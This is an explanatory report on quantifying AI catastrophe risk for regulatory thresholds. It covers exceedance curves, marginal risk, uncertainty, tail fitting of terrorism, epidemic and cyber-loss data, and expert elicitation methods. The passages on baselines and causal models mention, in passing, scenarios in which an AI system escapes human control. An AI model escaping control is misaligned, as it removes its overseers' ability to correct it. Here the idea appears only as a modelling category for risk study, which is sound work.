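# Estimating the Probability and Severity of Unprecedented AI Harms for Risk Thresholds

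## What a risk threshold needs and why past data fall short

A risk threshold for artificial intelligence (AI) sets how likely a harm of a given severity may become before a developer must add safeguards, delay a release or stop. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used such limits for decades, but in AI they remain mostly a proposal. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds beyond which they would deem severe risks intolerable (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). The companies could choose the measure, and most of the policies published since then rely on tests of what a model can do.

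The catastrophes that risk thresholds cover, such as an epidemic started with the help of an AI system, have not happened. Anyone checking whether a model exceeds a threshold therefore has to estimate a probability without past cases to count.

### Two kinds of limit

Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards for a model if people with no training in biology, helped by the model, pass a set of laboratory tasks at more than twice the rate of people with only a search engine. This rule is a capability threshold. A testing team can check it in weeks without estimating how many people would try to start an epidemic, how many would succeed or how many would die.

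Now suppose a regulator adopts a different rule, under which releasing a model must not raise the yearly probability of a deliberate epidemic killing more than 100,000 people by more than 1 in 100,000. This is a risk threshold, and no laboratory test can show whether a model meets it. To apply it, the regulator has to define the harm (only deaths from the infection, or also deaths in overwhelmed hospitals) and the population of events (every deliberate epidemic, or only those in which the attacker used this model). The rule also needs a time window, a probability and a severity. Small changes in these terms make a large difference. If twenty developers each add the permitted 1 in 100,000 a year, the total added risk is about 1 in 5,000 a year.

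Older industries have settled such details. Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts that limit into one catastrophic event per 114,155 aircraft-years. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

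*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found none that stated a tolerable risk as both a severity and a probability. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic loss. xAI's figures were more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion, and neither company gave a probability. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks, reproduced in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" without a figure. In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) still described the thresholds in use as largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

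Besides reluctance, one reason for this is that capabilities are much easier to measure than risk. Koessler and colleagues accept that, and recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds in practice. Even this plan requires an estimate of how much risk a given capability brings.

### Risk as a curve

Most of this work builds on a definition of risk from nuclear engineering. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) split the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each scenario forms a triplet with its probability and its damage, and the risk is the full set of triplets. Since nobody can list every scenario, they added a residual category for scenarios the analyst has not thought of, which also needs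 a probability.

An analyst ranks the scenarios by severity and adds up the probabilities of all those worse than a given amount. The sum is the exceedance probability for that amount. Plotting these probabilities against severity gives an exceedance curve, which starts at the probability of any harm and falls towards zero at the largest possible harm. The regulator's hypothetical rule above sets a limit at one point on this curve, 100,000 deaths. Regulators in other industries more often set limits at several points, so that the permitted probability shrinks as the death toll grows.

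Expected harm summarizes the curve in one number. It is the sum of each scenario's damage multiplied by its yearly probability, which gives the average harm per year and equals the area under the exceedance curve. Two hazards can have the same expected harm but very differently shaped curves. For example, hazard A is an industrial accident that kills 100 people and has a 10% chance of happening in any year, and hazard B is an epidemic that kills 100,000 and has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000. Both have an expected harm of 10 deaths a year.

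| Chance in one year of | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| more than 10 deaths | 10% | 0.01% |
| more than 1,000 deaths | 0 | 0.01% |
| more than 50,000 deaths | 0 | 0.01% |
| Expected deaths per year | 10 | 10 |

A limit on expected deaths treats the two hazards alike. A limit of 1 in 100,000 on events with more than 50,000 deaths forbids B and permits A, while a limit of 1% on events with more than 10 deaths forbids A and permits B. The hazards also leave different records, since a century of data would contain about ten accidents from A and, with 99% probability, none from B.

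For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick rejected the common formula that risk is probability times consequence and preferred "probability and consequence". Many who work on AI thresholds, including Anterola and colleagues, still start from expected harm because it lets them add up many routes to harm in one unit. But expected harm hides a distinction that matters when they compare their figures with the law. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An extra billion dollars of fraud each year, spread over thousands of victims, has the same expected harm as one billion-dollar attack each year, but only the attack is the kind of event the statute describes. When the severity distribution has a heavy tail, rare and very large events make up much of the total, so the average also depends on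 events that few data sets contain.

### What the AI adds

Epidemics and cyberattacks happen without AI, so an estimate for an AI threshold has to separate the risk AI adds from the risk that exists without it. The baseline risk is the risk without the AI capability in question. Uplift is the increase in what an attacker can do, or in the resulting risk, from access to AI. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with AI and the baseline.

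*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) examines one step of a cyberattack on a large company, the creation and use of malware. Forecasters had put a criminal group's chance of success at this step at 25% without an AI model, and cybersecurity experts thought that the models of the time would raise it to 30–35%. This uplift is for a single step, and estimating the damage would also require the number of attempts and the loss from each success.

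The usual formula for expected loss multiplies the number of attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm per success. Suppose criminals make 40 attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The baseline expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 60 and the success rate to 15%, the expected loss rises to $45 million, so the marginal risk is $25 million a year. Either change alone would add only $10 million. An evaluation that measures success rates but not the number of attempts can therefore miss more than half of the effect.

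Baselines for measuring the risk that AI adds can be hard to establish. Murray and colleagues note that there is no ordinary baseline without AI for scenarios in which an AI system itself escapes human control. Where a baseline does exist, Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks without AI to become ever harder to obtain as AI spreads through criminal and military operations in ways that outsiders cannot see. The word "marginal" causes further confusion because some developers use it for the risk that their model adds to what competitors' models already allow. A company could add almost nothing on that measure while the total risk grew.

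### Chance, ignorance and the skewed estimate

Next year's harm is uncertain for two reasons. The first is chance variation. Even if an analyst knew that the yearly probability of an attack was exactly 1 in 100, whether one occurred would still be a matter of luck. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which better evidence can reduce. The analyst may not know, for example, whether the probability is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. Kaplan and Garrick represented this uncertainty by replacing the single exceedance curve with a family of curves, each with a degree of confidence attached. For each level of harm, the 90% curve gives a frequency that the analyst is 90% confident the true frequency does not exceed.

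Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that most of the uncertainty about AI risk comes from ignorance. There is little historical data, outside researchers often lack access to the models, and developers cannot explain a trained model part by part as an engineer can explain an aircraft. The family of curves therefore often spans a factor of a hundred or more, so it matters which summary of it people quote.

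An analyst might give 90% credence to a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 and 10% credence to 1 in 100. The median, the value with half of the credence on either side, is 1 in 100,000. The mean is 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1 in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 1 in 100 estimate that the analyst thinks is unlikely to be right. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the median is a tenth of the limit, while the mean is about ten times the limit. A panel in which nine experts estimate 1 in 100,000 and one estimates 1 in 100 has the same median and mean.

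Smooth distributions behave the same way. Suppose an estimate of yearly damage follows a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the 90% credible interval, the range the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the truth, runs from a tenth of the median to ten times the median, the mean is 2.7 times the median. If the interval runs from a hundredth of the median to a hundred times the median, the mean is 50 times the median. The mean is the right figure for a bet on the coming year, because in Kaplan and Garrick's scheme the probability of an event on the next trial equals the average of its possible frequencies. Which statistic a regulator should compare with a limit is a separate policy question.

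### Why counting does not work

Insurers price house fires by counting past fires, but there have been no AI-assisted catastrophes to count. Statisticians can still use the absence of events to set an upper confidence limit on the yearly probability. If that probability is p, and the years are alike and independent, the chance of n years without an event is (1 − p) to the power n. This chance is 5% when p is close to 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the resulting "rule of three", which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 3/n for the rate after zero events in n trials.

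Fifty years without an event rule out, at the 95% confidence level, yearly probabilities above about 6%, but are consistent with both 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. To support a limit of 1 in 100,000 by counting alone, a regulator would need 300,000 years without an event. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, made the same point with laboratory animals. If none of a hundred falls ill, the experimenter can rule out high rates of illness but still does not know the true rate.

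The record for AI is far shorter, as about four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, restricts the rule of three to samples above 30. With n = 4, the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), excludes only yearly probabilities above 53%. Counting in months increases n, but the formula then gives a monthly limit, which is still equivalent to 53% over a year.

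A record with no events is still evidence, as Kaplan and Garrick insisted, and Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new facts, shows how much it should change an estimate. If an analyst gives equal credence to annual probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 and then sees fifty years without an event, the credence in the higher rate should fall from 50% to 38%. The mean estimate falls from 0.50% to 0.38% a year, so it still depends mostly on the analyst's initial credences.

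All of this assumes that the years are alike, which is not true for AI. New models change what an attacker can do within months, so years without incidents before a model's release are evidence about a different situation. Defences change too, and attackers adapt. When a bank closes one route, thieves look for another, whereas the wear on a reactor valve does not change in response to inspections. Jackson and colleagues add that incident databases often omit the part that AI played, so an analyst may not be able to determine from a count of incidents what caused them.

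### What analysts use instead

Records of losses from related events (terrorism, ordinary cybercrime and past pandemics) are the closest substitute for a direct count. Analysts can use them to estimate baseline rates and the shape of the loss distribution's tail, but not the effect of AI. To estimate that effect, they use Delphi panels and other structured methods of questioning experts, along with forecasts of catastrophe by specialists, practised generalist forecasters and AI models. Some of these are conditional forecasts of how much the risk would rise if an AI system passed a particular test.

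Causal models break the path to harm into steps that analysts can estimate separately. Analysts have built them for engineered epidemics and cybercrime. For loss of control of AI systems, which has no baseline or past cases, they work from scenarios. Earlier assessments of bioterrorism and laboratory accidents show how similar methods performed on other rare events. They also raise the question of how to test such an estimate before a regulator uses it to set a limit.

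## Past losses from terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics

Analysts use records of terrorist attacks, data breaches and epidemics to estimate the yearly frequency of events above some minimum size and their severity distribution, which gives the share of those events that exceed any larger size. Multiplying the frequency by that share gives the yearly rate of events above the larger size. If a region has 20 attacks a year that kill at least ten people, and 1 in 1,000 of those attacks kills more than 1,000, attacks that deadly should occur about once every 50 years.

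Analysts can count the smaller events, so they usually know how often events occur better than how quickly events become rarer as losses grow. To estimate the latter, they fit a curve to the largest events on record and extend it to larger losses. The result depends heavily on which curve they choose.

### Fitting and extending a tail

The usual choice is a power law. Above a minimum size x_min, the probability that an event exceeds size x is

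P(X > x) = (x / x_min)^(−a)

Each tenfold increase in size makes an event 10^a times rarer, so a smaller exponent a means a heavier tail. Many papers report a + 1 or 1/a instead, so readers have to convert these before comparing results.

Suppose an analyst knows how often attacks kill at least 100 people and wants the share of them that kill more than 100,000. The ratio x / x_min is 1,000. A modest drop in the exponent a, from 1.4 to 1.0, raises the share from about 0.00006 to 0.001, making an attack that deadly about sixteen times more likely.

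The standard way to fit a is maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the observed data most probable. For a power law, that value is the number of events divided by the sum of ln(x / x_min) across events. With x_min set at 10, three attacks that killed 20, 50 and 400 people give an estimate of 0.50, which rises to 0.87 without the largest attack. The standard error is roughly a divided by the square root of the number of events. Fifty events and an estimate of 1.2 therefore give a standard error of 0.17, which is too large to reliably distinguish an a of 1.0 from 1.4.

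The analyst also has to decide where the tail begins. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) sets out a procedure that many later studies follow. It fits a power law above each candidate starting point, x_min, and keeps the x_min that gives the smallest gap between the fitted and observed distributions. It then simulates data from the fitted law to see whether chance would often produce so large a gap. Finally, it compares the power law with alternatives such as the lognormal. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) reports that the procedure rejected simulated data that did follow a power law, and that it does not extend to tails with an upper limit.

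Extreme value theory provides a more general curve, the generalized Pareto distribution. For a wide class of distributions, it approximately describes the amounts by which events exceed a high threshold. Its shape parameter determines which of three kinds of tail it has. If the parameter is positive, the tail is a power law whose exponent a is 1 divided by the parameter. If it is zero, the tail eventually falls faster than any power law, as a lognormal does. If it is negative, there is a largest possible event. Engineers have used the theory to decide how high to build Dutch sea dykes. A drawback is that the analyst discards every event below the threshold, which often leaves only a few dozen.

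The exponent also determines whether the mean event size is finite. When a is above 1, the mean is a × x_min / (a − 1). When a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and the average of any actual record tends to rise as the record lengthens and larger events enter it. Real harms have some upper limit, so expected harm is finite but depends on that limit. The table below assumes a power law that starts at 100 deaths, with no event killing more than 10 million, and breaks down expected deaths by event size.

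| Deaths in the event | a = 1.4 | a = 1.0 | a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 61% | 20% | 3% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 24% | 20% | 6% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 10% | 20% | 13% |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 4% | 20% | 26% |
| 1 million to 10 million | 2% | 20% | 52% |

With an exponent of 0.7, about half of the expected deaths come from events that kill more than a million people. Only about 1 event in 800 is that large, so a record of 100 events has an 88% chance of containing none. An analyst who averaged such a record would miss most of the expected harm.

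### Another attack the size of September 11

Terrorism has the longest list of deliberate attacks with a death toll for each. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007 to estimate how likely it was that those forty years would include at least one attack as deadly as the one on New York on September 11, 2001. The database records 2,749 deaths from that attack and about 500 from the next deadliest, a coordinated truck bombing in Iraq in 2007.

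A simple version of their calculation starts with the 994 attacks that killed at least ten people. Above that size, a is about 1.4, so the chance that a given attack kills 2,749 or more people is (2,749 / 10)^(−1.4), or about 0.0004. The chance of at least one that deadly among 994 attacks is 32%.

Clauset and Woodard's full method allows for uncertainty in the fit. They removed the September 11 attack from the data, drew 10,000 random samples from the remaining attacks, each as large as the original list, then fitted a tail to each sample and averaged the resulting probabilities. With the start of the tail fixed at ten deaths, the power law gave 30%, with a 90% confidence interval of 20–41%. When they let each sample determine where its tail began, the estimate rose to 35% and the interval widened to 18–67%. Two other curves fitted the data about equally well. The stretched exponential,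 which falls off faster than a power law, gave 19%, and the lognormal gave 11%.

All of these figures support their main conclusion that an attack of that size was not a statistical outlier. The threefold gap between the lognormal and power-law estimates is more troubling for anyone setting a threshold, because it appears at a size that has already occurred once and widens at larger sizes.

The uncertainty grows quickly when the power law is extended to 100,000 deaths. At the historical average of 25 attacks a year with ten or more deaths, an exponent of 1.4 implies a yearly probability of about 6 in 100,000 for an attack that deadly. Clauset and Woodard give the exponent an error of 0.1 either way, which produces a range of 2.5 to 16 in 100,000. If a rule allowed a new AI model to add 1 in 100,000 a year, the allowed increase would be much smaller than the uncertainty in the baseline. The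 range also assumes that the power law holds for attacks 200 times as deadly as the Iraqi bombing, which nobody can check.

The estimate also depends on the database used. With a second database, whose broader definition of terrorism includes some genocidal and criminal killings, the estimated probability of a September 11-sized attack was 53%, with an interval of 12% to 85%.

The forecasts depended more on the frequency of attacks than on the choice of curve. Deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, so Clauset and Woodard made three forecasts for 2012–2021. Depending on the curve, the chance of at least one attack on the scale of September 11 was 4–12% with 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% with 2,000, and 64–94% with 10,000.

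The journal published the paper with a set of responses. Paddock (2013) reports in *Editorial* that the discussants questioned how best to model rare, extreme events, and whether terrorist attacks are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Attackers copy one another and wars produce clusters of attacks, which are both reasons to doubt this assumption. Clauset and Woodard concede that it fails for individual conflicts and over very long periods, but argue that it holds well enough for the whole world over a few decades. Data from before 1998 gave a similar overall hazard. The paper's estimates also depend on past policing and intelligence work, because the database excludes attacks that were stopped.

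### Epidemics and the limit of world population

Epidemics have a much heavier tail than terrorism. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths and estimated a tail exponent of about 0.62. This is well below 1, the threshold at which the distribution's mean becomes infinite.

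No epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so Cirillo and Taleb set an upper limit of 7.7 billion, the world population in 2020. They transformed the death tolls so that the limit moved to infinity, fitted the tail to the transformed numbers and converted the result back. This raised the average toll above the threshold from 13.9 million in the raw data to 20.1 million, and the average for all epidemics in the list from 4.9 million to 7 million. They call each new estimate a "shadow" mean because it includes events that the record is too short to contain.

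The average above the threshold depends heavily on the limit. With an exponent of 0.62, halving the limit would lower that average by about a quarter. The limit barely affects the fit, since even the Black Death, with some 137.5 million deaths, lies far below it. Some limit must exist because deaths cannot exceed the human population, but there are no data on how the tail behaves between the Black Death and human extinction.

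Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found no good evidence that a power law fitted better than a lognormal. The power law was adequate for the 21 largest epidemics, but the lognormal fitted significantly better once he included the smaller ones. Data he simulated from the fitted lognormal also showed every pattern that Cirillo and Taleb had read as signs of a power law. The power law's exponent rose from 0.34 with the threshold at 33,000 deaths to 0.45 at about 360,000 and above 1 at the highest thresholds, as expected if the true curve bends downwards.

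Corral used one list of epidemics to estimate, in three ways, the final death toll of an epidemic that has already killed a million people. The 18 such epidemics on record killed an average of 21 million people. The fitted lognormal gives 109 million, and a power law with an exponent below 1 and no upper limit gives infinity. Choosing the lognormal over the power law therefore offers little reassurance, and Corral warns that the risks from a lognormal tail can be enormous.

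A simple model of contagion provides a theoretical case for the power law. In the model, death tolls follow a power law with an exponent of 0.5 when each infected person infects exactly one other on average. Corral suggests that public responses could bring large epidemics closer to that rate of infection, because people take precautions when deaths rise. He considers the model highly idealized, and thinks it makes a power law plausible but does not show that the historical data follow one.

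Both analyses depend on an incomplete list of epidemics. The only one it includes between 737 and 1485 is the Black Death, while it includes eleven since 2008. Corral found that it omits ten Spanish epidemics that each killed more than 10,000 people. Cirillo and Taleb varied every death toll by up to 20% and deleted up to seven epidemics at random, and the exponent stayed below 1. These tests address errors in the recorded tolls and the influence of single events. But as Corral points out, resampling cannot correct for epidemics missing from the list, especially when large epidemics are more likely to be remembered than small ones.

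In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) assembled a larger and more even record of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They stopped at 1945 and left out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, so that the data would show how disease spreads without modern medicine. They measured intensity, the deaths per year as a share of world population, rather than total deaths, partly to avoid assumptions about the tail of the distribution as deaths approach the world population. Intensity followed a generalized Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.71.

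Their main advance was to let the frequency of epidemics change over time while keeping the distribution of intensity fixed. The yearly number of epidemics varied ninefold over the record. The influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 killed about 5.7 people per 1,000 each year, and under the fitted distribution about 1 epidemic in 285 is at least that intense. Around 1918, when roughly three new epidemics began each year according to the record, one this intense would be expected every 91 years on average. At the lower rate of 2000–2019, the average interval is 400 years. A conventional analysis that assumes a constant rate gives 235 years for both periods.

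Marani and colleagues put a 95% confidence interval of 332 to 489 years around the current figure. The interval is narrow for an event seen once in four centuries because it reflects only possible errors of up to 50% in the recorded intensities. It doesn't account for uncertainty about the shape of the tail, which Corral's results suggest is the larger problem, or for changes in the rate at which new diseases emerge. If that rate tripled, as Marani and colleagues think possible in the coming decades, the time between such pandemics would fall to 127 years.

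COVID-19 shows that the size of a past event can be hard to define, because recorded losses depend on both the hazard and people's efforts to contain it, and either may change. Marani and colleagues expect a pandemic of COVID-19's observed intensity every 59 years on average. They also considered a pandemic without lockdowns, contact tracing and quarantine, based on modelling that suggested up to eight times as many deaths in some countries. They expect an epidemic of that intensity every 209 years on average, which gives a 38% chance of one in a hundred-year lifetime.

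Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018), in *Pandemic risk*, cite a model built for the insurance industry that put the yearly chance of an influenza pandemic on the scale of 1918 at 0.5–1.0%, two to four times the 0.25% that Marani and colleagues' estimate implies. Some modellers simulate pandemics instead of fitting a curve to past losses. *Global health 2050*, a report on reducing premature death, describes work by Madhav and colleagues, who used historical and biological data to simulate tens of thousands of possible pandemics. Such simulations can include pandemics worse than any on record, but how often these occur in the simulations depends on assumptions about how diseases emerge and spread.

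### Data breaches and cyber catastrophes

Cyber losses have a shorter history, and much of the early work measured stolen records instead of money. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) studied 956 thefts or leaks of personal data, mostly in the United States, between 2000 and 2008. The sizes of events involving more than about 70,000 identities followed a power law with an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. The number of events rose steeply until July 2006 and then levelled off, but the distribution of sizes stayed the same.

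When the exponent is below 1, total losses grow faster than the length of the record, even if the number of breaches a year is constant, because a longer record is likely to include larger breaches. Under Maillart and Sornette's formula, doubling the length of the record should multiply the total number of stolen identities by about 2.6, which an observer could easily mistake for a worsening threat.

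Seven years later the pattern had reversed, with the frequency of breaches nearly constant and their sizes growing. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, merged two databases and examined 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each between 2007 and 2015. Breaches this large made up less than a tenth of all events but more than 99% of the stolen records. The exponent fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015.

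Wheatley and colleagues also found strong statistical evidence of a maximum breach size, which they estimated at about 200 million records and expected to grow by half in the next five years. In December 2016, Yahoo disclosed that attackers had taken data from more than a billion accounts in 2013. The theft fell within the study period, but no database had recorded it. Wheatley and colleagues had warned that their data were incomplete, with sizes missing for almost 40% of events, but their estimated maximum was based on the breaches that companies had found and reported.

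Such an error has a large effect on the average. With the exponent and maximum that Wheatley and colleagues estimated for 2015, the mean size of a large breach is about 6 million records. Raising only the maximum, to a billion, increases the mean to 16 million. A single unreported event can therefore more than double the expected harm without changing how well the model fits the 619 breaches in the data.

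Incidents that hit many organisations at once are closer to the catastrophes that AI thresholds cover, but few have occurred. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) started with a catalogue of only 24 cyber catastrophes in thirty years, too few to estimate the tail of the loss distribution. They enlarged the sample with smaller incidents of the same type, using a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and identify more than 150 incidents with at least two victims each. They used the number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims in each year, as a proxy for economic loss.

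The incident sizes were consistent with a power law with an exponent of 0.74, so an incident ten times larger is about 5.5 times rarer. The largest incident in the data was the 2023 attack on users of MOVEit, a file-transfer program. Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event 100 times as large would occur every 206 years on average. Using a generous estimate of the MOVEit attack's cost, they put the losses from such an event at $200 billion. They conclude that the insurance market could bear this, since two natural disasters in the past twenty years cost as much.

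The figure of 206 years is very uncertain, because it is an average over 10,000 refitted samples with a standard deviation of 621 years. Averaging waiting times also gives a lower estimate of the risk than averaging yearly probabilities. If two equally credible fits give 20 years and 400 years, the mean waiting time is 210 years. But the yearly probabilities are 5% and 0.25%, which average 2.6%, or one event in 38 years. The mean yearly probability across the 10,000 refitted samples must likewise be higher than 1 in 206.

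Older losses fit the extrapolation poorly. It predicts one event ten times the size of the MOVEit attack every 28 years, but if that attack cost $1 billion, the catalogue contains nine such events between 1998 and 2026. Henderson and colleagues reply that 82% of the catalogue's losses fell between 1998 and 2004, and that only one event since 2005 qualifies if the MOVEit attack is assumed to have cost slightly more. This defence works if mass computer worms like those of the early years will not return. Anyone who suspects that AI could bring back something similar has reason to keep those years in the data.

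Cyber modellers also disagree about which distribution to use. The lognormal fit Henderson and colleagues' data slightly better than the power law, though the difference was not statistically significant. They kept the power law because they wanted a worst case. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) describes a tool that estimates a single organisation's exposure by drawing losses from a lognormal, and acknowledges that this understates the extreme tail. That may be acceptable for a company budgeting for ordinary incidents, but a regulator's threshold for the worst event in a century depends largely on that tail.

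Henderson and colleagues suspect that even their own extrapolation is too pessimistic, because victims react. During the 2017 NotPetya attack, companies that heard the news switched off their computers before the malware reached them. Such reactions limit the largest events more than small ones, but they take time, so they would help less against an attack that spread faster than the news.

### Deliberate epidemics and the effect of AI

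These records contain almost no deliberate epidemics, the biological harm that most concerns AI developers. The epidemic lists consist of natural outbreaks, and chemical and biological attacks are rare at every size in the terrorism data. Clauset and Woodard fitted the data for each weapon type separately and estimated a 2.3% chance (interval 0 to 8.5%) that chemical and biological attacks would produce an event on the scale of September 11 over the forty years, compared with 37% for explosives.

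Combining the frequency of past biological attacks with the severity of natural epidemics would give an unreliable estimate of the risk of a deliberate epidemic. Most past attacks used agents that do not spread from person to person, so their frequency is weak evidence of how often someone might release one that does. Natural epidemics start in one place with whatever pathogen has evolved, while an attacker could choose the pathogen and release it in several cities, or could fail to start an epidemic at all. Modellers have therefore had to assume a severity, such as the 2.5 million deaths from an engineered epidemic used in one model of AI-assisted attacks.

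Cybercrime and conventional terrorism have better baselines, but it is hard to estimate how AI would change them. If AI doubled the number of attacks without changing the distribution of their sizes, attacks of every size would become twice as frequent, and a regulator could detect the change by counting small attacks. If AI made attacks more severe, the effect would be concentrated in the tail. Suppose the exponent for terrorist attacks fell from 1.4 to 1.2, while the number of attacks that kill ten or more people stayed the same. Attacks with more than 1,000 deaths would become 2.5 times as frequent, and attacks with more than 100,000 deaths would become 6.3 times as frequent.

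A regulator relying on attack data would take years to detect a change in the exponent. Even if the old exponent is known exactly, distinguishing 1.2 from 1.4 with reasonable confidence takes about 150 to 200 attacks that each kill at least ten people. At the historical average of 25 such attacks a year, that would take six to eight years, while developers release new models every few months.

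## Delphi panels and other structured expert elicitation

Experts can estimate a risk within months, while attack records can take years to show that it has changed. For harms that have never happened, expert judgment is often the only source of a number. In structured expert elicitation, organisers fix the questions in advance, record each expert's uncertainty along with the answer, and combine the answers by a stated rule. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) allows two weeks to four months for preparation and two to six weeks for the questioning.

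### From judgment to number

The organisers first have to choose the experts. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) cites research from many fields in which experience, qualifications and peer recommendations did not predict who would judge uncertain quantities well. One person sometimes outperforms a group, but organisers can rarely identify that person beforehand, so they do better to recruit a diverse group.

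Each question needs an answer that a third party could later look up. "Will AI soon cause a catastrophic cyberattack?" does not meet this standard because experts can disagree about "soon", "cause" and "catastrophic" even after the event. "How many hospitals in the European Union will report cancelling operations in 2027 because of ransomware?" is much better, provided the organisers also name the register they will use for the count.

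For a quantity like this, an expert following the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, then states how likely the truth is to lie between the two bounds. An expert might give a low of 10 hospitals, a high of 60 and a best guess of 20, with 60% confidence in the interval. To compare experts who state different confidence levels, analysts rescale each interval to a common level. To convert this expert's interval to 80%, they multiply each bound's distance from the best guess by 80/60, which gives a range of about 7 to 73 hospitals.

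Experts give the bounds first because people who begin with a best guess tend to stay close to it. For the probability of a single event, experts give only a lowest, a highest and a best estimate. The protocol omits the confidence question here because people struggle to say how sure they are of a probability.

The protocol does not define "best guess", so one expert may report a mean and another the most likely value. For heavily skewed quantities, the two can differ by a factor of ten or more. An analyst who needs a full distribution for a simulation has to assume what the experts meant and what shape the distribution has.

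After the first round, the experts see one another's answers and discuss them. They may find that they answered different questions, for example if some counted postponed operations as cancelled. Hemming and colleagues advise organisers to hold back most background data until this stage, because experts may anchor on any figure they see first. Each expert then gives a second, private answer. Finally, either the group agrees on one number or an analyst calculates it. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* calls these approaches behavioural and mathematical aggregation, respectively.

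### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model

In a Delphi panel, experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers over several rounds, usually in writing. Anonymity reduces the influence of senior or forceful members. But answers can also converge because people dislike standing out, so agreement in the last round is weak evidence that the panel is right.

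IDEA is a modified Delphi process with two rounds of private estimates and one facilitated discussion, and it does not aim for consensus. Its developers refined it in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. In that tournament, adding a discussion to a standard Delphi process made the answers more accurate. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* reports that IDEA also performed well compared with prediction markets in early studies.

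Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol with questions about the Great Barrier Reef. They randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups and asked them to estimate 14 quantities, such as turtle strandings and water temperatures, that monitoring programmes would soon measure. The groups' pooled answers were almost always more accurate than individual answers, and discussion and revision improved both.

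Cooke's classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in 1991, gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. Writing such questions takes specialist knowledge. In *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model*, a study of an oyster parasite, two international specialists helped write 15 calibration questions and therefore could not join the panel of 18.

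In Cooke's model, each expert gives three values for every question: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and one that it has a 95% chance of falling below. These values create four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The analyst compares these expected shares, p, with the observed shares, s, by calculating

2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

where N is the number of questions. A chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom converts the result into a calibration score, which is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

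Suppose one expert's four ranges contain 1, 7, 6 and 1 of 15 true answers, while another's contain 3, 5, 4 and 3. The first expert scores 0.97 for calibration and the second, whose intervals were too narrow, scores 0.02. The analyst multiplies each score by a measure of how informative the expert's intervals are, so very wide intervals get little weight. The analyst may also exclude anyone whose calibration score falls below a cutoff. If both experts' intervals are equally informative, the first expert gets about forty times the weight of the second.

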